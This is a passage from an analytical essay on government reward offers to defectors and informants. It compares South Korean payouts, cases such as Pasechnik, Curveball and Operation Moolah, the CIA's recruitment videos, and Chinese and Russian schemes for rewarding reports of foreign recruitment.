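The CIA (1949) told the House Armed Services Committee in a memo that it wanted this power for intelligence work and that the power had nothing in common with humanitarian immigration proposals. Someone who sent RFJ a single good tip would therefore have to compete for a place with agents who had worked for the CIA for years. The 1955 law on illegal nuclear material, whose residence clause appears in OpenJurist's *50 USC 47c*, sets no annual limit on admissions, but it seldom applies to foreign programs.

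### What South Korea pays

South Korea had taken in 34,580 North Koreans by March 2026, according to the Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*, and it pays some of them for what they bring. Its law provides "due compensation for information or equipment" based on practical value, Ji reported in *S. Korean payouts for classified N. Korean intel quadrupled since last year*. In 2017 the government announced it would raise the maximum payment for intelligence from about $217,000 to $860,000, or 1 billion won, according to WVTF's *Amid Kim Jong Nam Furor, South Korea Hikes Reward* (2017).

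Defectors can also be paid for weapons they bring with them, including small arms, tanks, guided missiles, aircraft and ships, much as the United States once offered to pay MiG pilots. An official quoted by the German broadcaster DW said the rewards were raised in 2017, for the first time in 20 years, because North Koreans were hesitating to defect without knowing how they would make a living in the South.

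Few defectors receive anything close to the maximum. In 2022 the government paid a total of 398 million won (about $296,000) to 64 people, according to The Korea Times' *Rewards for quality information suggest rise in defection by elite N. Koreans* (2023). One person received 148 million won, and nobody received less than 3 million. After subtracting the largest payment and 3 million won for each of the other 63 people, 61 million won remains, so at most eight of them can have received 10 million won (about $7,400) or more. These sums do not support the newspaper's suggestion that the record number of recipients might mean more of the North's elite were leaving, since most of the 64 evidently knew little that the government valued highly.

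The ordinary resettlement package is worth more to most defectors than the reward. A single person receives 8 million won in basic benefits and 16 million for housing, about six times the average reward in 2022, excluding the largest. The government also arranges a rental apartment, pays a training allowance, and covers some or all of the tuition at many schools and universities. About 900 people at police stations work on defectors' personal protection.

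Defectors may need that protection for the rest of their lives. In 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a man to five years in prison for spying on defectors for North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *South Korean man sentenced to 5 years in prison for spying* (2026). He had offered to sponsor a defector group and obtained videos of its activities in return for a Bitcoin donation. The court said such information could be used to harm defectors or their families. Private investigators he hired also found a serving military officer's unit, home and schedule for 2.5 million won (about $1,800), and a defector's address might cost no more to find.

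### Six cases

The best-known insiders and their fates appear below. The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, were not defectors, because they informed on a smuggling network while living in their own country. These cases probably make defection look worse than it is, because intelligence agencies keep quiet about people who resettle successfully.

| Insider | Access | Payment or promise | Disclosure | Independent check | Fate |
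|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Pasechnik, Soviet Union, 1989 | Director of an institute in the secret biological weapons program | No known reward; refuge and a research job in Britain | A nationwide program to make weapons from plague, smallpox and other diseases | Visits to four sites in 1991, a second defector, and the Russian president's admission in 1992 | Died of a stroke in Britain in 2001 |
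| Ken Alibek, Russia, 1992 | Second-ranking scientist in the same program | No known reward; refuge in the United States | The program's structure, weapons and research | His account and Pasechnik's agreed on the main points; some later claims remain unconfirmed | Built a career in American biodefense |
| Hussein Kamel, Iraq, 1995 | Head of the weapons industries and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law | Refuge in Jordan | Past weapons programs, and the destruction of the weapons | Documents that Iraq handed over after he fled, and searches after 2003 | Went home in 1996 and died in an attack within days |
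| "Curveball", Iraq, 1999 | Engineer who claimed to have worked on mobile weapons plants | Refuge in Germany, and reportedly a salary | Biological weapons factories on trucks | Inspections and postwar searches contradicted him | Stayed in Germany and admitted in 2011 that he had lied |
| The Tinner family, Switzerland, early 2000s | Suppliers to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who sold nuclear technology abroad | Up to $10 million from the CIA, according to unnamed officials | The network's dealings, including sales to Libya | A ship's cargo seized in 2003, and equipment that Libya gave up | Years in custody, then convictions in 2012 |
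| Shahram Amiri, Iran, 2009 | Researcher at a university linked to the defense ministry | $5 million from the CIA, according to unnamed officials | Unpublished information on the nuclear program | None in public | Went home in 2010; Iran executed him in 2016 |

The two largest sums in the table went to people who later spent years in prison, and the most useful defector is not known to have received any reward. Six cases are too few to show that money does harm, but they suggest that an agency should worry less about the size of a payment than about whether it can check the insider's story and keep the person safe.

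### How Pasechnik's account led to inspections

Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union presented as a civilian biotechnology organization but used to develop weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty doesn't provide for routine inspections. British officials already suspected that the Soviets were cheating. Christopher Davis, an intelligence officer who debriefed Pasechnik, says in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the British had "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons.

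Few people in the West had heard of Pasechnik, so officials were cautious about his claims at first, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. They questioned him for months and shared the results with Washington. On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal documents to show that the Soviet leadership responded by continuing the cover-up. The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the program. In late July, officials met in Moscow to draft what Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze would tell his American counterpart, including the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

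In January 1991, after months of negotiation, a small British and American team spent two weeks visiting four supposedly civilian sites, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Their hosts had removed whatever they could and prepared cover stories for the rest. At Obolensk, near Moscow, Davis entered a dark steel chamber and asked for a light. The hosts said the bulb or the switch was broken, and when a colleague handed him a flashlight, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and would not let go. The inside of the chamber's door was heavily dented, as it would be after explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had made the dents with a hammer while fitting the door. In Siberia, the staff halted the tour for about an hour to make telephone calls after the team asked about smallpox.

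Davis had debriefed Pasechnik and expected to find a weapons program, so his impressions of these places don't independently confirm Pasechnik's account. The dented chamber is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Pasechnik's word. The strongest confirmation came a year later from people with their own knowledge of the program. In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, told British leaders that the program had continued. Alibek fled to the United States the same year, and his account confirmed Pasechnik's, according to Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*.

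Before anyone could prove Pasechnik's account, inspectors could use it to decide where to go and what to ask. But it could not make Moscow cooperate. Eight months passed between the protest and the visit, which was enough time to clean a laboratory. The Times reported that Alibek credited Pasechnik's revelations with persuading Gorbachev to end the program, but Hoffman found that the stonewalling continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials visited four more sites in October 1993 and January 1994 under an agreement reached in September 1992. When the Frontline interviewer suggested that no outsider had ever seen the Russian Defense Ministry's own biological weapons facilities, Davis did not disagree.

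### Curveball's trucks

Claims by Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, were harder for inspectors to check than Pasechnik's because they concerned mobile factories rather than fixed laboratories. He arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum, and over the next two years he told German intelligence officers that he had helped to build plants on trucks for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about 100 reports based on it, but they would not let American officers question him until 2004. By then Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had described the trucks to the United Nations Security Council, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

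The presidential commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that Curveball had supplied virtually all the intelligence on the mobile plants and had made it up. An empty site could not disprove his story, since the trucks might have driven away.

Some of Curveball's details could be checked, though, and one failed. He had described trucks moving through a building at a site near Baghdad, but satellite photographs taken in 2001 showed a wall across their path. Analysts decided that Iraq had probably put up the wall to fool the satellites. They could have dismissed any contrary photograph the same way.

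The analysts also believed that three other informants supported Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his original report. Other officials kept using it, so the evidence from the four sources looked much stronger than it was.

Curveball also benefited while people believed him. German journalists later reported that the intelligence service had paid him a salary through a front company, and he eventually became a German citizen. Some American investigators thought he had invented the trucks to win asylum. He told The Guardian in 2011 that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. Either motive gave him good reason not to correct the story once his hosts had accepted it.

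### What the buyer wants to hear

Hussein Kamel's defection shows how documents can make up for an unreliable witness. After he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraqi officials led UN inspectors to a farm where boxes of papers on banned weapons were hidden, and blamed him for hiding them. Iraq had admitted only a month earlier that it had made biological agents, and it now admitted putting them into bombs and missile warheads. Much of the benefit of his defection came from these disclosures, which Iraq made because it feared what he would reveal. Inspectors could check the papers against import records and buildings without having to trust Kamel, who had run the concealment himself.

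Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as proof that inspectors learn more from defectors than from searches, but they did not mention this statement. It became public only weeks before the 2003 invasion. The American team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had indeed destroyed its stockpiles in the early 1990s.

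Alibek had less obvious reasons to exaggerate. In *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the Soviet program. He later worked in American biodefense for institutions that won federal research money. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2007 that some scientists doubted his more alarming claims. One claim concerned a virus that combined smallpox with another disease, which Davis thought was probably at the edge of what the program was attempting. None of this discredits the main account, which Pasechnik had given three years earlier. But a defector who earns his living from what he knows has a reason to keep making new claims, so an agency should help him find work that does not depend on his old secrets.

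### Relatives and a reason to stay

Neither Alibek nor Pasechnik went back. Alibek brought his family with him, and Pasechnik's wife and children were eventually able to join him in Britain. He worked for ten years at a government microbiology center and then founded a company to develop treatments for cancer and infectious diseases.

Amiri left his wife and young son in Iran when he disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009. He surfaced in the United States a year later in contradictory videos, saying in one that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him and in another that he was free and studying. Unnamed American officials told The Washington Post that the CIA had paid him $5 million, which he left behind when he flew home in July 2010. Officials suspected that Iran had pressured him through his family. Iran first welcomed him as a hero, then imprisoned him, and hanged him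 in 2016 for passing secrets to the United States.

Kamel took his wife and children to Jordan. He had hoped to lead the opposition to Saddam Hussein, but the exiles rejected him. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq. Within days, members of his own clan killed him, his brother and several other relatives.

The Tinners, a father and two sons, had sold Khan centrifuge parts while secretly helping the CIA, and American officials credited such help with exposing the network. Swiss prosecutors still wanted to try them for breaking export laws. One son, Urs, spent more than four years in custody. The Swiss government destroyed many of the case files, which included nuclear weapon designs, and a parliamentary committee criticized it for going too far. The three men accepted convictions in 2012 and served no further time in prison. A shipping agent in Singapore or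 Dubai who answers an RFJ offer runs the same risk, because the State Department cannot promise that another country will not prosecute him.

### Why few Iraqi scientists talked

In November 2002 the United States backed two plans to get Iraqi weapons scientists and their families beyond Saddam Hussein's reach. On November 8 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave UN inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help interviewees and their families leave the country. Twelve days later, according to Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven*, the Senate approved a bill to admit up to 500 weapons scientists and their families in exchange for information. Its sponsor, Joseph Biden, hoped it would help disarm Iraq peacefully, but the House did not act on it.

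The inspectors got few private interviews. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003, that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. He said nobody could rule out pressure on scientists inside Iraq, and that he would soon ask for interviews abroad. The inspectors left Iraq 11 days later, before they had held any interviews abroad.

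Fear explains much of this. Senator Patrick Leahy said in the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) that many people thought the scientists expected to be executed if they helped the inspectors. He also said they had refused all private interviews, which was no longer true by then. A scientist who left with his wife and children would still have had parents, brothers and cousins in Iraq. Blix did not want to pressure anyone into leaving, and he said publicly that his inspectors were not running a defection agency.

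The two plans also depended on each other. The Security Council could let a scientist travel but could not give him a country to live in. The Senate's bill would have given him one, but it was not law, so even a willing scientist would have had to leave Iraq without knowing where his family would live the next year.

The Senate passed a revised version on March 20, one day after the American attack began, according to Agres in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*. It never became law either. Under the U.S. Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), the limit of 500 applied only to the scientists, and the Attorney General could also admit parents, married children and other relatives. At four people per family, that would have allowed in 2,000 people, as many as the CIA's power allows in 20 years. In return, the scientists would have had to cooperate fully and give up most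 of their rights to fight deportation until they became permanent residents. No court could have reviewed the Attorney General's decisions.

The bill required "critical and reliable information" about an Iraqi weapons program. It covered anyone who had worked on one "at any time", whereas the 2002 version had covered only work since 1998. A scientist who truthfully reported that his program had ended in 1991 could therefore have qualified under the bill's wording. But the officials judging him would have been sure that the weapons existed, so they would probably have decided that he was lying or too frightened to talk. Someone who described trucks full of anthrax would have seemed more helpful. To avoid rewarding the wrong man, Congress would have had to promise residence for any truthful account, whatever it contained, and inspectors would have had to move the scientist's relatives out of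 Iraq before questioning him.

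## Using an offer to make a rival distrust its own staff

A reward offer can harm a rival even if nobody answers it. Iran's security officers do not know how many people have written to RFJ about the nuclear program. If they suspect that someone has, they have to investigate everyone who could have.

After a reward is announced, the rival's security officers can vet staff again, which takes up investigators' time and interrupts everyone else's work. They can also assign minders and monitor phones. If they separate teams so that each person knows less, an engineer may spend months on a problem that another team has already solved. Restricting travel and foreign contacts makes the work less attractive to people who could find other jobs. Security officers have a personal reason to overdo all this, because ignoring a public warning before a leak is more likely to end their careers than investigating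 a loyal engineer.

The paying government can add to the suspicion by announcing a payment without saying who received it. After RFJ's two anonymous payouts over North Korea's finances, any banker or broker who handled an account that was later frozen may look like an informant.

### Four informants and a hundred innocent people

Suppose a weapons program employs 10,000 people, and five of them are informants. The security service screens everyone with a method that catches 80 percent of informants and wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal staff. It flags four of the five informants and about 100 loyal staff, so only about one in 26 people flagged is an informant. The table changes one assumption at a time.

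| Situation | Informants found | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five informants, one screen | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| No informants, one screen | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Five informants, a stricter screen that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% | 4.8 | 500 | 1% |
| Five informants, and a second, independent screen of everyone flagged | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |

The second row shows why an offer can work even if it produces no tips. The number of innocent people flagged depends on the number of loyal staff, so the service flags about 100 of them whether or not it has any informants. The last row shows that a careful rival can avoid most of this harm with a second check, although, as with tips, that check must not rely on the same evidence as the first.

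Most of the harm falls on the people flagged. They may lose their jobs or their freedom, and some governments execute people for spying. The program may lose little. If each of the 104 people flagged in the first row is off work for three months, it loses 26 years of labor, about a quarter of one percent of what 10,000 people do in a year. It loses more if those people are hard to replace, or if the new security rules slow everyone down. A 2 percent slowdown across the whole staff would amount to 200 years of lost labor annually.

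The paying government also loses four of its five sources, because the screen has caught them. It therefore has to choose between the information and the disruption.

### The $100,000 MiG

The United States tried this on enemy pilots in the Korean War. In April 1953 General Mark Clark, who commanded the UN forces, launched Operation Moolah, which offered $50,000 to any pilot who flew a modern combat jet to South Korea and another $50,000 to the first. He mainly wanted a MiG-15, the best Soviet fighter. American aircraft dropped more than a million leaflets in Russian, Chinese and Korean, and 14 radio stations broadcast the offer.

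Distrust was among the aims from the start. A news agency caption from May 2, 1953, said that communist pilots now had to watch each other as well as fight, according to Friedman's *Operation Moolah*. Clark's chief of psychological warfare said that month that he did not expect to see a single MiG. A British paper of 1958 described the offer as primarily a way to make enemy commanders screen their pilots and perhaps reject good ones. By then it was known that no pilot had defected during the war, which gave some reason to play down the hope of getting an aircraft.

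American officers claimed large effects on enemy flying, but each claim has another explanation.

| What American forces reported | How the offer could explain it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No MiGs flew for the first eight days | Commanders grounded everyone while they screened pilots | Bad weather |
| MiGs flew 21% fewer sorties in May and June than in the 60 days before the offer | Commanders trusted fewer pilots | The Soviet Union was withdrawing its pilots after Stalin's death in March |
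| American pilots shot down 13.6% of the MiGs they met, up from 4.4% in the previous 90 days | Loyal but unskilled pilots replaced better ones | The Soviet withdrawal, and American fighters waiting near the airfields to attack MiGs as they took off and landed |
| Someone jammed the offer in Russian but not in Korean or Chinese | Moscow feared defections | Moscow was hiding its pilots' part in the war |

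The claim about the eight days may be false. According to other records, UN airmen sighted about 166 MiGs on April 30, 30 on May 1 and 44 on May 2, all within that period. An American general quoted in The National Interest's *Operation Moolah* inferred from the absence of enemy aircraft that the enemy had probably been screening out unreliable pilots, but he conceded that the weather could have been the cause.

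The rise in MiG losses is better evidence that something had changed. General Glenn Barcus, who commanded the American fighters, gave half the credit to psychological warfare and half to his pilots, but he could not measure either share. *Minds then Hearts*, a dissertation on psychological warfare in Korea, found that being unable to prove such effects made the military more skeptical of the method.

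### The pilot who came later

On September 21, 1953, eight weeks after the armistice, a North Korean lieutenant named No Kum-sok landed a MiG-15 at Kimpo airfield near Seoul. An editors' footnote to Cutler's *Memorandum in re Surrendered MIG* (1953), a White House record, says No asked for the reward. He said he had never heard of it, and Kadena Air Base's *The MiG 15 and the Kadena Connection* supports his account. He told Friedman that no leaflets fell on his base in Manchuria and that his unit had no radio. He thought a pilot who did see the offer would not have believed it or known what a dollar could buy. He believed a promise of freedom and a job in America would have been more persuasive.

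American officials had a reason to prefer No's version. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, proposed that No refuse the $100,000 on the ground that he had acted from conviction. The pilot eventually accepted the money through a trust fund, but decades later he still maintained that he had not come for it. His account is more detailed than the footnote and is probably right. If so, the one MiG that arrived does not show that the offer attracted anyone.

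No's career is more useful as evidence about screening. He was vice chairman of his battalion's Communist Party organization, and he denounced fellow pilots for not hating the enemy enough while he was planning to escape. In early May 1953, just after the offer, air force headquarters summoned his vice battalion commander for a week, and a rumor spread that it was investigating No's loyalty. No never learned the purpose of the trip and went on flying. If this was vetting prompted by the offer, it cleared a pilot who was planning to escape. Screening for political enthusiasm will tend to pass anyone who has learned to fake it. North Korea reportedly executed five of his fellow pilots after he escaped.

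His arrival also started an argument in Washington about whether to keep the offer open. Cutler recorded that Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to announce that it was still valid so that the Soviets would not know which of their pilots they could rely on. President Eisenhower was unconvinced. In the State Department's *The President to the Under Secretary of State (Smith)* (1953), he agreed that the government had to pay No, but he would have withdrawn the offer and let the communists collect their plane. He expected few other pilots to come, because communist governments punished people by torturing their families.

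Eisenhower's point is a good answer to anyone hoping for more MiGs, but it is less effective against Radford's plan, which only needed to make commanders worry. Still, a government that holds its pilots' families hostage may worry less about pilots defecting, so the threat to relatives could reduce both defections and distrust. The UN command soon canceled the offer for further MiGs, according to Time's *You Kill Us*, and nobody found out whether Radford was right. John Allison, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought the cancellation had made American policy on defectors look more principled and less mercenary. He was writing while officials still hoped to persuade No to decline the money (Allison, 1953).

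### The CIA's public invitations

The CIA now also advertises for informants. By the end of 2024 it had posted instructions in Russian, Mandarin, Persian and Korean for contacting it over Tor. It released Mandarin videos in 2025, and another video in February 2026 about a fictional Chinese officer who contacts the agency after deciding that his leaders protect only their own interests. In the text accompanying that video, the agency asks for information from people in the military, intelligence, diplomacy, economics, science and advanced technology.

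CIA director John Ratcliffe said the 2025 videos were meant to recruit Chinese officials, particularly dissatisfied ones, according to Mint's *Beijing vows 'necessary measures' after CIA recruitment ad targets disaffected Chinese military*. He may also have wanted to sow distrust, but an official with that aim would have little reason to say so in public, and Radford made his case in private.

The governments' public replies show little about what they did, including whether they began new searches for traitors. After a Russian-language video in January 2024, the Kremlin's spokesman joked that the CIA had chosen the wrong website, since Russia had blocked X. China called the 2025 videos a "naked political provocation". After the one in February 2026, it promised "all necessary measures", but NDTV Profit's *Espionage Clash* noted that it didn't specify any.

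Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for espionage. China's Commerce Ministry responded in September 2026 that it would act under laws such as the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that the exchange raised tensions shortly before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders.

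China had already broadened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023, and Xi Jinping had been removing senior officers for more than two years before the February 2026 video. A further dismissal, or a new travel rule for AI researchers, could therefore be part of a policy that began before the videos, and would not by itself show that these messages have made Beijing trust its officials less.

### When innocent people's suffering is the method

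When a government offers a reward to make a rival distrust its own staff, the plan works by causing wrongful suspicion. The government therefore can't call any punishment of innocent people that results a regrettable side effect, as the sponsors of an ordinary reward offer could. In the invented program, most of the disruption would come from the rival's suspicion of the hundred people who never contacted anyone.

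Supporters can argue that the rival decides how to treat its own staff, and that delaying a nuclear weapon may save far more people than the investigations harm. This argument is serious when the weapon is real and the delay is likely. But the paying state still bears responsibility, because its officials would be counting on the rival to overreact. Those officials would also need better evidence of a delay than anyone produced for Operation Moolah.

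Public offers also help a repressive government justify what it already wants to do. After Ellis's remarks, a Chinese official who wanted to stop a semiconductor engineer from meeting foreign colleagues could quote the CIA's deputy director. The rival can also take precautions once it sees an offer. After the November 2026 offer, Iran could move its nuclear scientists and equipment less often, or tell fewer people when it did.

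The people most likely to leave or lose their posts are often those most willing to speak. A loyalty screen tends to flag people who complain, have relatives abroad or keep in touch with foreign scientists. Some of them might have answered an inspector's questions honestly or argued against building a weapon. If the program replaces them with people like the young No, who seemed more zealous than his comrades, it loses critics without necessarily becoming more secure. The IAEA would then have fewer candid people to interview, which is a serious drawback for a government that says its purpose is verification.

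### Separating disruption from ordinary security

To show that an offer disrupted a program, an analyst needs to know what the rival would have done without the offer. The best evidence would be an internal order that cites the offer as the reason for new vetting. A dated record of security measures before and after the offer would also help, because it would show which measures were drafted too early to be a response.

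When such documents are missing, comparing groups can help. Clark offered money only for combat jets. If North Korea's MiGs stayed on the ground while its propeller planes kept flying in the same weather, screening would be the more likely reason. If the propeller planes stopped too, the weather would be the more likely reason. For a weapons program, an analyst could compare the laboratories named in an offer with similar ones it left out, and check whether the restrictions eased after the offer ended.

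Tighter security does not prove that an offer disrupted a program. The analyst would also have to find delayed tests, unfilled posts or skilled people moved to other work, and rule out causes such as sanctions and bombing. That will be very hard for Iran's nuclear program. Israel was locating and killing senior Iranians months before the November 2026 offer, so Iran's security services already had good reason to look for informants. The analyst could not assume that the offer caused a new wave of arrests.

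## How China and Russia reward reports of foreign recruitment

An engineer who gets a message from a foreign recruiter can accept the offer, ignore it or report it to his own government. China pays for useful reports, while Russia relies mainly on a promise not to prosecute people who come forward in time. Anyone designing such an offer has to consider what the engineer would gain or risk by reporting it.

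### What China pays

In April 2017 Beijing's state security bureau began paying people who reported useful information on spying by hotline, by letter or in person. Payments ranged from 10,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $1,450 to $72,000), according to Xinhua's *Beijing to reward informants on spying* (2017). Sixth Tone's *Beijing Wants Leads on Foreign Spies, Will Pay Tipsters $70,000* reported that the bureau reserved sums above 100,000 yuan for "particularly prominent" information that led directly to stopping or exposing foreign spying. The bureau received nearly 5,000 tips in a year, according to ARC Watching's *中国､報奨額200万円の密告奨励制度を新設* (2022).

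The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and counterintelligence agency, issued national rules for rewarding informants in June 2022. CISTEC (2023), a Japanese center for trade security, published a full translation. Foreigners and residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan can also earn rewards, but state security staff and others with a legal duty to handle such cases cannot.

| How much the report helped | Beijing, 2017 (yuan) | National rules, 2022 (yuan) |
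|---|---|---|
| Somewhat | 10,000 to 50,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Significantly | 50,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Greatly | 100,000 to 500,000 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| Exceptionally, in a serious case | No separate tier | 100,000 or more |

China's top national reward tier starts at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), and the rules set no maximum, although some Chinese social media users joked that the price of a traitor had fallen from 500,000 yuan to 100,000 because there were now so many, according to CNN's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs* (2022).

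A report earns a reward only if it is specific and tells the authorities something they did not already know. The authorities must also confirm the report and find that it helped to prevent, stop or punish a threat to national security. If several people separately report the same thing, only the first receives a reward. So if a recruiter writes to ten engineers in one laboratory, each has a reason to report before the others do.

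The ministry can award a certificate instead of cash, and it can hold a ceremony if the informant consents. A certificate may help the career of an engineer at a state laboratory more than 10,000 yuan would, because it is official evidence of loyalty.

Officials must keep the informant's identity secret. An informant whose report puts him or his close relatives in danger can ask for protection. He may report anonymously, but to collect a reward he must give enough information for officials to identify him. The rules also provide for action against employers who retaliate or who fail to pass on an employee's report.

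A person who invents a report to frame someone or to collect money can face prosecution and must return any reward. The rules do not list honest mistakes as punishable. An employee who is unsure about a colleague's foreign friend therefore risks little by making a report, but the colleague may face an investigation.

### Cash, leniency and a trip home

The National People's Congress Standing Committee revised China's Counter-Espionage Law (*中华人民共和国反间谍法*) in April 2023. The law counts accepting a task from a foreign spy organization, or going over to one, as espionage. It also covers illegally giving other foreign organizations state secrets or any documents and data that concern national security and interests. An engineer who sent such data to RFJ therefore could not defend himself by arguing that the State Department is not a spy agency.

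The law also lets the authorities reduce or waive punishment for a spy who turns himself in, and reward him if he then gives them major help. Someone forced or tricked by foreigners into spying while abroad may avoid prosecution if he shows remorse and promptly tells a Chinese embassy or, once home, the security authorities.

Keeping quiet is harder for people in sensitive jobs. Under separate rules that CISTEC also translated, organizations on a state security list must brief staff before foreign trips and interview them afterwards. A scientist who turned down a recruiter at a conference abroad would have to decide whether to mention it in that interview. The law requires citizens to report espionage, though its penalties for individuals apply mainly to those who refuse investigators' requests for evidence.

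### The cases China publicizes

In April 2026 the ministry described three employees whom foreign agencies had recruited abroad, according to Sing Tao Headline's *国家安全︱间谍机构捉「黄脚鸡」式策反 驻外人员卖机密被捕* (2026). An acquaintance took one of them, Guo, to a brothel, where local police caught him. A foreign intelligence officer resolved the matter, then blackmailed him with photographs. The embassy provision is meant for people like Guo, but to use it he would have had to tell his employer about the brothel visit he wanted to hide.

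Another of the three, Zhao, was studying abroad when a foreign officer promised to pay him and help his whole family emigrate. He later took a job in the Chinese defense industry and passed on military information. After his arrest, he learned that his supposed foreign bank account was a trick. The ministry said the large payments that foreign agencies promise are like checks with no money behind them.

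In contrast, an account that China's secrecy regulator oversees posted in November 2026 that an official named Ma had received more than 1 million yuan for over 100 intelligence reports, including 35 state secrets. The post said that a court had sentenced him to death and confiscated all his property. Reuters could not verify the post, according to CNA's *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country* (2026). If both stories are true, some foreign agencies pay their sources and others cheat them, and the people they approach cannot easily tell which agencies will pay.

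Three days later the ministry publicized three cases from border regions, described in Global Times' *China's MSS Exposes Foreign Espionage Cases* (2026). A man named Zhang photographed a military site for a woman he had met online. Wang, who was unemployed, took pictures for a supposed photographer who offered 500 yuan per assignment. An online contact asked a taxi driver named Luo to fetch a laptop from a secret facility. Guards stopped him at the entrance and told him no such employee worked there, and he promptly reported the contact. The authorities took legal action against Zhang and Wang. The ministry presented Luo as an example to follow, but the newspaper does not mention a reward for him.

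### Russia's way out

Russia punishes treason under Article 275 of its Criminal Code. *Условия наступления уголовной ответственности за государственную измену*, a local authority's guide to the article, describes treason as hostile activity against Russia's security by a Russian citizen acting on behalf of a foreign state or organization. In 2023 the maximum sentence rose from 20 years to life, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Foreigners who spy in Russia face up to 20 years under a separate article.

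In July 2022 Russia also made it a crime to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or organization, under Article 275.1. The penalty is three to eight years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million rubles, according to 24 Kanal's *В России засекретили выплаты военным и вербовку заключенных*. The Ukrainian outlet, citing a Russian investigative site, reported that human rights advocates call the offense "treason lite" and that investigators often upgrade the charge to full treason. The State Duma (2022) act also lets courts confiscate the proceeds of this offense, so a convicted informant could lose the foreign money.

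The information does not have to be secret. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) keeps a list of unclassified facts that it considers dangerous in foreign hands, and 24 Kanal reported in November 2026 that the list now included the salaries, bank accounts and debts of defense industry workers. A payroll clerk at a missile factory who answered a foreign offer for information about the factory's finances could face prosecution without having seen a classified document.

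A note to Article 275 releases a person from criminal liability for treason if he voluntarily reports it in time, or otherwise helps to prevent further damage to Russia, and has committed no other crime. In August 2026, an FSB officer in Luhansk, a Ukrainian region that Russia occupies, told Russian state media that anyone contacted by Ukrainian recruiters should report it immediately (Теляшев, 2026, *ФСБ призвала сообщать о контактах с украинскими спецслужбами*). The day before his remarks were published, two men in Luhansk had been detained on suspicion of gathering information for an attack on a local minister. They face life in prison, and a confession would probably come too late to count as voluntary. The FSB in Moscow has made the same promise to Ukrainians living in Russia (Life.ru, *ФСБ*).

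It is debatable how soon a report must be made to count as timely. Антонов, in *Государственная измена и шпионаж*, set out several possible readings of the note and proposed improvements. Someone who has already passed on one document has to confess without knowing which reading investigators will use.

Russia has no known public scheme that pays cash to people who report their own recruitment. Its counterterrorism law allows rewards for helping to prevent attacks, and the FSB can pay informants secretly, so some people who come forward may be paid. But the FSB's public appeals promise freedom from prosecution, which helps only people who have already broken the law, not an engineer who simply deletes a recruiter's first message.

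### Accept, ignore or report

| Choice | What the insider may gain | How certain and how fast | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the foreign offer | Anything from 500 yuan for some photographs to millions of dollars | Small payments can come quickly; a large public reward usually depends on a result and on officials' discretion | Prison or execution, confiscation of the money, and reprisals against relatives |
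| Refuse and say nothing | No money, but no attention from the security service | Immediate | Investigators later find the message and ask why he hid it |
| Report in China | A certificate or cash, and leniency if he has already helped the recruiter | Cash comes only after the authorities have dealt with the case | He attracts suspicion, or the service asks him to keep the contact going |
| Report in Russia | Release from liability for treason | Depends on whether officials accept the report as voluntary and timely | He has confessed, and they may reject the report |

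China's cash rewards are much smaller than a large foreign reward. A Chinese engineer who cared only about money would prefer a one in 300 chance of $5 million from a foreign government to a guaranteed $15,000 from the ministry. RFJ advertises $5 million for information on North Korea's finances.

China's rewards compare much better with what foreign agencies seem to pay for ordinary spying. Wang would have needed 20 assignments to earn 10,000 yuan, the most the lowest national tier pays for a single report. Ma received roughly 10,000 yuan per assignment, if the official account is accurate. The Chinese scheme is therefore more competitive for people who can photograph a fence or notice a stranger than for the few whose knowledge might earn millions abroad.

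China's cash rewards may not come quickly. The ministry must start the reward procedure within 30 working days of confirming the report and dealing with the threat, but those first steps could take years. Officials must then notify the informant within 10 working days of deciding on a reward.

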